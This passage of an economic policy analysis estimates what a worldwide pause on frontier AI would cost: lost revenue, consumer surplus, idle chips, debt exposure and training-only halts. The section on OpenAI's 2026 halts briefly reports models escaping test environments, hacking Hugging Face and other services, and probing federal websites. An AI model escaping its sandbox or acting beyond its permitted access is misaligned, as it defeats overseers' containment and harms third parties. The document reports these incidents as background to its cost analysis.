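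The growth in these figures depends partly on new models. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn suggest that customers stop raising their spending when a new model disappoints them. The counterfactual sales during the halt therefore already include sales of models that would have come out in those months. To avoid counting the same loss twice, D should cover only the effects of delayed models after the restart. A training halt would let today's sales continue, but it could still slow sales growth by delaying new models.

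### What the sales figures leave out

People who use a chatbot for free bring in little or no revenue, so almost all of their loss from a pause would be consumer surplus. Advertising turns a small part of that surplus into revenue. OpenAI's advertising had reached an annualized $3 billion (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*), which is about 6% of its annualized sales.

AI developers' sales also don't include all the revenue of businesses that build on their models. Suppose a software company buys $60 of tokens from Anthropic and sells a coding tool to its own customers for $100. The monthly total includes only the $60. In a switch-off, the software company would lose the other $40, less any costs it could avoid.

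This problem is harder for large technology companies. An office suite would still work without its AI assistant, so most subscribers would probably keep paying, perhaps after demanding a discount. Search and social media companies also use AI chips to rank results and choose advertisements. If those systems shared data centers with frontier models, and the halt covered whole buildings, the companies could lose a very large amount of advertising revenue. A plan could prevent most of that loss by letting companies move such work to exempt machines before the halt began.

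### Customers who do not come back

The table assumes that sales return to their old path on the day the machines restart. But some customers would probably stay away for a while, and little would stop them from leaving. According to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's customers "can walk at any time."

Because the leading competitors would be shut down too, customers could not switch to one of them until the restart. One company's lost customers might then become another's new ones. These transfers would not change total revenue, but they would matter a great deal to the companies. In a staged restart, the first company to pass verification could sign up its rivals' customers while the rivals were still waiting.

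A lasting loss to the whole industry comes only from customers who have stopped buying frontier AI from anyone. If a share L of sales is missing at the restart and returns steadily over m months, the extra revenue lost is about

R(restart) × L × m / 2

where R(restart) is what monthly sales would have been by then. In the middle case, after a twelve-month halt, that is $30 billion. If 20% of sales were missing and took a year to return, the industry would lose another $36 billion, which adds about 14% to the $260 billion lost during the halt. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has ever switched off a whole AI industry and turned it back on.

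Anthropic's customer figures leave it unclear whether customers would return after a pause. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and Sacra puts their share of revenue at 74%. Organizations of that size often build a supplier's product into their own systems, which would give them a reason to return. But existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Most of that spending was therefore less than a year old, and the customers presumably still remembered how to work without the product.

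The social loss from customers who stay away is smaller than the revenue loss. A customer who chooses not to go back to frontier AI has found a substitute that is nearly as good for the money, or better. The AI company loses its surplus on the sale, but the seller of the substitute gains some, and the customer is no worse off than if they had returned. However, customers who stay away because they fear another halt are giving up a service they would otherwise prefer. A credible promise that verified data centers will stay on could bring many of them back.

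## What would users and the wider economy lose?

A full switch-off would probably cost users more than it would cost AI companies. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and many paying customers would pay more if they had to, so sales figures leave out a large consumer surplus. Economists estimate this surplus from surveys or from what happens when people lose access.

### Paying people to give up AI

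Because a free service has no price, researchers ask people how much they would want to be paid to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson's first estimate of the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States was $97 billion in 2024. They multiplied an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). They compared the result with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

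For a newer estimate, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They recruited the sample online to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, and said whether they would take it.

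The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the probability that someone accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The average valuation is the area under the curve that shows the share of people who would refuse each amount from $0 to $500.

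| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so that 12% accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. If those people needed $1,000 each, the average would be about $185. The total therefore depends heavily on a small group whose valuations the researchers could not measure.

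Whether people paid for AI was a poor guide to how much they valued it. Only a quarter of the sample had a paid subscription, and subscribers' median valuation was just $2.90 a month higher than that of otherwise similar people who used AI equally often. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 higher than that of infrequent users.

The estimate could be too high, because nobody in the survey actually gave anything up and people usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. It could also be too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might demand more than twelve times the monthly payment to go a year without AI, and their user count leaves out people over 64.

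The question also doesn't match a real halt, because respondents presumably imagined that everyone else would keep their AI tools. Part of a chatbot's value at work is that it helps people keep up with colleagues and competitors, and that part disappears when those colleagues and competitors lose their chatbots too. But respondents probably also assumed that the companies they deal with would go on using AI.

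The total surplus for Americans is about $14 billion a month, close to the middle estimate of $15 billion for AI sales worldwide. The gap between surplus and revenue looks much smaller than it did in 2024, mainly because businesses now buy so much AI. The survey excludes most of what those businesses gain and all users outside the United States.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Several groups of economists have used the ban to measure what people lose without a chatbot, mostly by comparing Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries over the same days. They took their data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

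*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the earliest result, using data on more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. Italians became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, but output then recovered. Releases are rare, however, with only about 2.4% of these users making one on a given day, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

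Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared four working days before the ban with four after it for more than 36,000 users. Experienced developers' overall output did not change, although they completed somewhat fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban. One explanation is that beginners in 2023 lost more time to ChatGPT's coding mistakes than they saved by using it.

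*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and reached a different result. It tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect, because software teams work in cycles of design, coding and testing. The productivity figure is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so actual users probably lost more.

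The ban affected financial markets as well as programmers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban and that the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) provides a similar test by examining stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Cheng told Lee that fears of one outage shutting down the market were unwarranted because financial institutions could use competing tools.

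Outages have since become much more common. The internet measurement company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four leading AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Businesses can prepare for outages by signing up with a second AI company.

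### Why a worldwide halt would be different

When Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian programmers lost one product but could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Many people also reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. VPNs would not help in a worldwide switch-off because the service would be unavailable in every country. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the ban, so few companies had reorganized their work around it.

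Postponing work becomes harder as a halt goes on, but people also have more time to hire staff, relearn skills and set up replacements. The monthly loss would probably peak early, when postponing work was no longer practical but the replacements weren't ready.

The closest small-scale test is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a diary study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to avoid all chatbots for four working days. The participants went back to web searches, which they now found laborious. They also asked other people for help, although many felt they were imposing. Some worked overtime, some accepted lower quality, one stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and others waited for the study to end.

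Some participants also found that they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and two found human help more useful than a chatbot's. These gains would offset some of the loss in a halt. However, the study probably missed the tasks that depend most on AI. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

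### How much work depends on AI

In late 2026, 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Much of this use seems to be light. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

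Most users think AI helps them. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Eight in ten said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who saw any contribution to their organization's operating profit had barely changed in a year. Gallup found a similar gap in organizations that had adopted AI, where 65% of employees reported a positive effect on their productivity and 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done.

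Pay and working hours have also changed little. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matched Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. It ruled out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbots may still have been useful, since workers may have used the time saved to do better work or take on new tasks. The data also predate the widespread use of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision.

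Research on programmers suggests why large gains on individual tasks can shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools together increased saved code changes by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to steps that people still have to do, which hold up the rest.

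If the effect reversed fully, taking the tools away would reduce these developers' releases by about 23% (1 − 1/1.3). That is well above the 6.4% fall in Italy in 2023, though the two figures come from different measures and samples. Better evidence is hard to get. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into selection problems when it compared developers' work with and without AI, and suggested paying participants more to improve compliance. Developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests that they would miss it.

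### What people would use instead

When a service disappears, a customer's loss depends on the next best option. Let V be the value of a task to the customer, P the price of having AI do it, and C the cost of getting it done some other way. The loss is

Loss per task = min(V, C) − P

Suppose a company pays $2 for an AI review of a contract that a lawyer would review for $60. Without the AI, the company would hire the lawyer if the review is worth $200 to it, and would lose $58. If the review is worth only $20, the company would skip it and lose $18. Many of the tasks people now give to AI are probably like the $20 review, since few people paid someone to do them before.

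The cost C would rise in a worldwide halt because everyone would look for replacements at once. A company could find a freelance programmer easily enough during a one-day outage, but if thousands of companies wanted one in the same week, programmers' rates would go up and some companies would find nobody. Part of the increase in cost would be a transfer to the programmers, but the work they would otherwise have done would be a real loss. Older software, such as search engines and spell-checkers, could serve extra users at little cost, although people would have to do more of the work themselves.

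Models the halt doesn't cover would be the best substitute for many people. Phones and laptops can run small models that summarize, translate or answer simple questions. For someone who would accept $11 a month to give up AI, a small model and a search engine might be almost enough. Organizations could run stronger open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on clusters small enough to be exempt. These clusters could serve only a small fraction of current demand, so their owners could charge very high prices.

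The more capable these substitutes are, the less users lose from the halt, but the less it restricts AI research, because an exempt cluster that can replace a company's coding agent can also help someone do that research.

### Cyber defense, automated coding and exemptions

Some uses have no good substitute because the work is urgent or people can't do it fast enough. Cyber defense is probably the clearest case. A security team that uses a frontier model to find and repair flaws in its software would have to use slower methods, but attackers could still exploit flaws they already knew about and run open-weight models on exempt or hidden hardware. Some of the losses from a successful attack would fall on people who had never used AI.

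Automated coding is harder to judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub by February 2026, according to METR. Monthly changes on the site rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, as Engadget reports in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. Coding agents are the most likely cause. Human programmers could not replace that much activity, but the modest effect on releases suggests they would not need to replace all of it.

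Maintaining existing software could be a bigger problem than the loss of new software. A company may depend on code that an AI agent wrote and no employee fully understands. One developer in the diary study said he was unable to catch a bug after months of copying code to and from a chatbot. If a payment system failed during the halt, engineers with his habits might take days to repair what an agent could have fixed in an hour. Several months' notice would let companies document such systems and practice repairing them.

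Governments could exempt the most critical uses. If these took 5% of the compute but provided 20% of the surplus, exempting them would reduce the loss by a fifth while keeping 95% of the compute off. The saving would be smaller if companies persuaded governments to exempt less important work, and nearly every company would have a reason to try.

Exempt sites would also bring back the problem of verifying data centers while they run. If there were only a few sites, inspectors could stay there permanently, but they would still find it hard to check what the models were doing. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a general coding agent can write code for AI research. A narrow exemption for repairing existing systems would therefore be safer than one for all coding, though inspectors would need to see some of the work to enforce its limits.

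### Do official statistics miss most of AI's output?

Some economists argue that official statistics greatly understate the growth of AI. In a paper described by Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they put the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimate that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. One of the economists, Anton Korinek, is affiliated with Anthropic, though he did most of the work before joining.

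The estimate starts with US spending on AI computing, which rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing capacity grew faster than spending, at more than 200% a year. The estimate then adjusts for better algorithms, using the falling price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests and assumptions about how much cheaper training is becoming. By this measure, output grew by 2,271% in 2025, to nearly 24 times its 2024 level. GDP at current prices shows far less growth, because the price of a given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises.

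A reader of the newsletter objected that GDP measures spending on final goods and services, and asked what value AI adds beyond that spending. One answer is consumer surplus, but the 24-fold increase doesn't measure that either.

If output grew nearly 24-fold while spending grew 2.4-fold, the price of a unit of quality-adjusted output fell to about a tenth of what it was. A customer who always spends $100 on AI, whatever the price, would then get ten times as much for their money. Adding up their gain as the price falls gives $100 × ln(10), or about $230. Valuing the extra output at the old price would give $900, which is too high because most of that output was not worth the old price to them.

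So the economists are probably right that official figures miss a large gain, but their growth rate for quality-adjusted output is a poor guide to what users would lose. In the survey results, the average user's valuation rose by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, and total consumer surplus rose by almost half. If users' benefits had kept pace with quality-adjusted output, they would have increased several times over. Quality-adjusted output is more useful for measuring what the chips could produce.

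### A range for the monthly loss

Estimating users' losses from a full switch-off requires several assumptions. For individuals, the American survey value of $14.4 billion a month has to be scaled up to cover the rest of the world, then reduced to the share that a halt would destroy, because survey answers are exaggerated and substitutes are available. No survey provides a comparable starting point for businesses, so the estimates below assume that they account for two-thirds of AI sales and gain some multiple of what they pay.

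| Monthly loss to users | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide value, relative to the US | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Share really lost | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| Individuals' loss | $5 billion | $17 billion | $43 billion |
| Sales to businesses | $6 billion | $10 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Surplus per dollar of business sales | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| Businesses' loss | $3 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |
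| Total | $8 billion | $27 billion | $76 billion |

The low figure of $0.50 is close to the textbook monopoly case, where customers' surplus is half the seller's. The high figure of $2 is a little below the gain from a single year's price fall, which is $2.30 per dollar. The surplus from business sales also has to cover the losses of those businesses' own customers, which gives a reason to doubt the low figure.

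The monthly surplus would probably have kept growing without a halt, but people would gradually find better substitutes during one. If these two effects roughly cancel, the monthly loss stays constant, and a twelve-month halt would cost users $96 billion in the low case, $324 billion in the middle case and $912 billion in the high case. In the middle case, users would lose about 40% more than the $234 billion of producer surplus that AI companies and their suppliers would lose.

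## What happens to idle chips, debt and new investment?

Switching off an AI data center saves little money, because most of its costs do not depend on whether the machines are running. The owner has already bought the chips, often with borrowed money, and may have signed long contracts for the building and the power supply. If lost sales leave the owner unable to pay, the damage could spread to lenders and suppliers, and eventually to businesses outside AI.

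### What an idle cluster still costs

Suppose a company owns 50,000 AI chips that cost $35,000 each, or $1.75 billion. Spreading that price evenly over the chips' useful life gives depreciation of about $1.6 million a day if they last three years and $1.2 million if they last four. With a three-year life, chips left idle for an eighteen-month halt would lose half their purchase price, or $875 million.

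The company would also have to keep paying for financing, building space and some of its electricity. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, financing the chips costs about $340,000 a day. If each chip needs a kilowatt with cooling, the cluster needs 50 megawatts, and a building with that capacity might rent for $250,000 a day (assuming $150 per kilowatt a month). Electricity would normally cost $120,000 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The halt would save only part of that, because large customers often pay a utility to reserve capacity whether they use it or not. The table assumes this fixed charge is a third of the electricity bill.

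| Cost per day | Continues during the halt | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips | $1.2 million to $1.6 million | – |
| Interest | $340,000 | – |
| Building lease | $250,000 | – |
| Electricity and reserved power | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $1.8 million to $2.2 million | $80,000 |

These are the owner's costs. Society's loss is the surplus the chips would have earned, because the $1.75 billion is a sunk cost. If each chip would have rented for $2.50 an hour, the cluster would have earned $3 million a day. Subtracting the electricity saved leaves a loss of about $2.9 million a day, which already covers depreciation, interest and the lease. At $1 an hour, the loss would be only $1.1 million a day, less than the continuing costs. If the chips would have stood idle anyway for lack of customers, the halt would cost society nothing, although the company's accounts would show the same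 depreciation.

Companies generally buy chips only if they expect the rent to cover all of these costs, so when the rent is unknown, $1.8 million to $2.2 million a day is a reasonable first estimate of the real loss from this cluster.

### OpenAI's two training halts

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. The first halt came in July, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

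Parts of the halt lasted longer than two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. Smaller training runs continued, and Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products did too.

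The second halt came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026, Associated Press) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and expected to pause again as AI develops.

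OpenAI's own account linked the halt to a different incident. On September 20, an agent in a supposedly isolated test environment found a gap in the network filtering and reached an outside chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The halt covered training, evaluation and internal inference in which the newest models used tools, but ChatGPT and the service that sells model access to other businesses kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on October 1. The halt lasted about six days if it began with the announcement on September 25, and up to eleven if OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident.

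OpenAI has not published a dollar cost for either halt. In August it said only that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." Experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but that estimate excludes the cost of stopping training. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, and this extra use continues after training resumes.

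Leaving the 50,000-chip cluster idle for two weeks would cost $17 million to $22 million in depreciation. OpenAI's chips were probably not all idle, since it could use them for smaller runs or for serving customers. Its revenue rose by about half in the quarter that included the summer halt and the start of the September one, so neither halt seems to have interrupted sales much. A full switch-off would idle all the chips and stop those sales too.

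### Would a worldwide halt preserve the chips' value?

A chip that is switched off hardly wears out. It loses value mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money, which lowers the rent customers will pay for the old one. If a worldwide halt also delays the newer chips, existing ones could be worth almost as much at the restart as when they were switched off.

Suppose a chip earns $15,000 in its first year after avoidable costs, then $12,000, $9,000 and $6,000 in the next three years before its owner retires it. At the end of the first year, it has $27,000 left to earn. A halt then lasts all of the second year.

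| What happens during the halt | What the chip earns after the restart |
|---|---|
| Newer chips arrive a year late and demand returns in full | $27,000 |
| Newer chips arrive on time and demand returns in full | $15,000 |
| Newer chips arrive a year late and weak demand halves the rent | $13,500 |
| Newer chips arrive on time and weak demand halves the rent | $7,500 |

In the best case, the owner loses only a year's interest, about $1,600 at 7%. In the worst case, the owner loses almost three quarters of the chip's remaining earnings. A halt in only one country would be especially bad for owners there, because newer chips would keep arriving and foreign competitors could take their customers.

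A worldwide halt would probably fall between these extremes. Chip factories would lose orders, but engineers could keep designing the next generation unless the agreement also stopped design work. Factories might also keep producing chips to fulfill existing contracts, and the stockpile would then lower chip rents when computing resumed.

Demand for chips is likely to hold up better in a short halt than in a long one. Anthropic was paying well above its usual contract prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so there would probably be plenty of work for existing chips after a six-month halt. After eighteen months, more customers would have found substitutes and more AI companies might be insolvent. Lenders could then seize chips and sell them all at once. A strict cap on development after the restart would reduce demand further.

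Even if the chips keep their value, society loses a year of computing. In the best case, the old chip can earn $12,000 in the year after the halt because the halt has delayed the better chips customers would otherwise have had. Much of the value the owner keeps therefore comes at customers' expense. Subtracting that value from the total loss without also counting what customers lose from the delay would understate the cost.

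### Data-center spending and growth

A halt could also stop companies from building new data centers. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the Vanderbilt University policy paper *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026). The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts the figure at about $670 billion, and at almost $1 trillion worldwide. The $700 billion is about $58 billion a month, nearly four times the middle estimate of monthly AI sales worldwide.

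Myers West told a Senate committee in June that this spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reached $130.65 billion in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). To reach $700 billion for the year, the four companies would have to average $190 billion a quarter for the rest of the year.

Some descriptions of this boom exaggerate how much it adds to the US economy. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but does not say whether the estimate subtracts imports. GDP includes only what a country produces. When an American company imports a $35,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $35,000. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to it.

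If full-year 2026 spending rises by 71%, it will be about $290 billion higher than in 2025. In a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, that would add 0.9 percentage points to growth if everything bought were produced there. Assuming half of the spending goes to imports, it would add about 0.45 points. The true figure would be lower still, because these companies also build data centers abroad.

If all of this spending stopped for a full year, and the import share stayed the same, GDP would directly fall by about $350 billion, or 1.1%, which is more than the spending's contribution to growth. Foreign chip makers would lose most of the other half of the spending.

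Some of the workers and materials would go to other projects. Ramzanali notes that the boom has made it harder to hire electricians and has delayed other construction, and Myers West argues that it is drawing capital away from manufacturers and small businesses. An electrician could move to a hospital project fairly quickly, but a factory built to make AI servers would be harder to repurpose. If a quarter of the domestic workers and equipment stayed idle for the year, the lost output would be about $90 billion.

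Postponing investment also saves money, which the earlier estimate of lost producer surplus leaves out. In the middle case, about $80 billion of the $260 billion in revenue lost over twelve months would have come from growth, and companies would have needed more machines to earn it. If those machines would have cost 50 cents per dollar of extra sales, going without them for that year would save about $40 billion. That would reduce the middle estimate of lost producer surplus from $234 billion to about $194 billion, before adding the cost of any idle workers and factories.

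A pause-and-verify plan does not have to stop construction. Companies could finish the buildings already under way and install verification equipment before switching on any chips, which would keep many builders and suppliers in business. But the companies would need money to continue, and AI companies with no sales would find it hard to borrow.

### Who has lent the money

Technology companies used to pay for most data centers from their profits, but they now borrow much more. They issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, according to Myers West. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expected hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and internet businesses, to sell more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings.

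Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. The central bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Many of the commitments involve special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that borrow to build a data center and then lease it to a technology company. The debt does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet, although the company may have promised to pay rent for years or to cover the lender's losses.

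Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, also finance data centers. Ramzanali points out that much of the funds' money comes from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts, so ordinary savers could bear losses on loans they don't know about.

The companies also depend heavily on one another. Myers West reports that OpenAI has made over $1 trillion in deals with chip makers and other suppliers, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Some suppliers have invested in the AI companies that buy from them, so during a halt a supplier could lose both a customer's payments and the value of its shares in that customer.

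The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It also says that AI investment has supported global growth and that recent market swings have had only limited effects elsewhere. But AI companies were still making sales during those swings. In a full switch-off, most of them would lose their AI revenue at once, so lenders could not count on healthy AI companies to take over the failing ones' data centers.

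### When falling share prices become lost output

In the week before the Bank of England's report, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. That loss is about 17 times the $234 billion of producer surplus that a twelve-month halt would destroy in the middle case. It mostly reflected investors' changed expectations about future profits, since the data centers kept running that week and customers received the same services.

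Share prices would probably also fall sharply in a halt. Part of the fall would reflect the lost surplus, which the cost formula already counts. Another part might reflect fear of stricter rules after the restart, or a belief that shares had been too expensive. According to the Bank of England report summarized in 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), prices still looked high on some measures even after the recent falls, and depended on companies earning the AI profits that investors expect.

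Lower share prices can still reduce output by making shareholders spend less. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI crash as severe as the dot-com crash of 2000 could erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Assuming households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or nearly 2% of US output. Some businesses would then lay off workers.

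Defaults are more dangerous when lenders have borrowed money themselves. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans using $10 of its own capital and $90 of borrowed money. If data-center owners default and the bank loses $5, half of its capital is gone. To return to its old ratio of loans to capital, it must either raise new capital or cut its loans to $50. A factory unconnected to AI might then be unable to borrow for new equipment. A fund that lends savers' money without borrowing would not have to cut its lending in this way, but its savers would still lose money.

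Ramzanali similarly distinguishes a crash within the AI industry from one that spreads to the whole economy. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq index fell 80% and 200,000 people lost their jobs in Silicon Valley. In the 2008 crisis, losses on housing loans spread through banks and other lenders, and nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. AI companies have borrowed enough to make the second kind of crash possible, but many of the largest borrowers also have profitable businesses that would keep running during a halt. Smaller cloud companies that do little besides rent out AI chips are the most likely to default.

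The cost formula excludes lost output outside the AI industry, so an analyst should add it separately. If a twelve-month halt had a 10% chance of causing a crisis that cost 3% of US output for a year, the expected loss would be about $96 billion. Both percentages are invented. A longer halt would make a crisis more likely because more borrowers would run out of cash.

### Who would bear the loss

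Contracts would determine who bears the loss first. Suppose an AI company rents a data center for $100 a month, and the owner uses $70 of that to repay a loan. The table shows who loses the $100 under four arrangements, ignoring electricity costs.

| Arrangement during the halt | AI company | Owner | Lender | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease stays in force | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The government suspends the lease and the owner defaults | $0 | $30 | $70 | $0 |
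| The government suspends the lease and makes the loan payments | $0 | $30 | $0 | $70 |
| The government suspends the lease and the lender waits, with interest | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Each row adds up to $100 because compensation and loan relief are transfers. They can still reduce the total cost of the halt by preventing defaults, which can lead to lawsuits, rushed sales of equipment and less lending to other businesses.

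Postponing loan payments would probably be the cheapest way to prevent defaults in a short halt. If the chips keep most of their value, the lender will eventually get its money back. In a long halt, the owner's debt would grow while its chips became outdated, so the lender might only be postponing its loss. Lenders would be more willing to wait if they knew when the machines would restart.

Governments could cover interest without taking over the debt. Myers West cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies worldwide would issue more than $500 billion of AI debt in 2026. At an assumed rate of 6%, a year's interest on that amount would be about $30 billion. Older debt would add to the cost, but governments could exclude companies like Microsoft that can pay from their other businesses.

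Public support for AI companies would be controversial. Ramzanali argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies or their lenders after a crash, and that any financial relief should give the public something in return, such as shares in the companies. Myers West wants Congress to stop what she considers a bailout already under way. They object to taxpayers covering the losses of companies that invested too much. A government-ordered halt, by contrast, could make a sound investment fail. But companies that expected full compensation would have a reason to borrow more before the halt began.

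Payments to owners and lenders would do little for construction workers whose projects stopped, or for employees of suppliers that closed. Ramzanali proposes making unemployment insurance more generous and using abandoned data centers for a public cloud service. The insurance could help from the first weeks of a halt, but the public cloud could open only after its data centers passed verification.

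Compensation could also affect how long the halt lasts. Owners who receive full payment for every idle day have little reason to hurry. Paying them only after they let inspectors in would give them a reason to cooperate early, and reducing payments once a site could have passed verification would encourage them to finish the verification work.

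## How much cheaper would it be to stop only training?

A halt that stopped only model development would probably cost a quarter to a third as much as a full switch-off of the same length. Customers would keep their services, and AI companies would still have revenue to pay their lenders. Companies could also use some of the chips freed from model development to serve more customers. The main cost would come from better models arriving later, which is much harder to estimate than lost sales.

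### Moving compute to customers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has published the most detailed proposals for this kind of halt. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) begins with a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers, and any chips they can't use that way stand idle. This would rule out frontier training, although staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies could stockpile training data for later.

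The group sees this pause as a stopgap, after which companies could resume some development if they reserved minimum shares of their compute for other uses. For example, 70% could go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost of improvements that also benefited its competitors. The safety share could start at about 5% and rise if the arrangement worked.

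The group also suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then get new models before the company's own researchers could use them. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap on development compute is about as good as this delay or slightly better, mainly because a cap slows progress immediately. They would prefer to combine the two.

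*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed such a cap, along with audited reports on how companies use their chips. A company would log every job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check the totals. The table shows the paper's example of a company's compute before and after it shifts chips away from development.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
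|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
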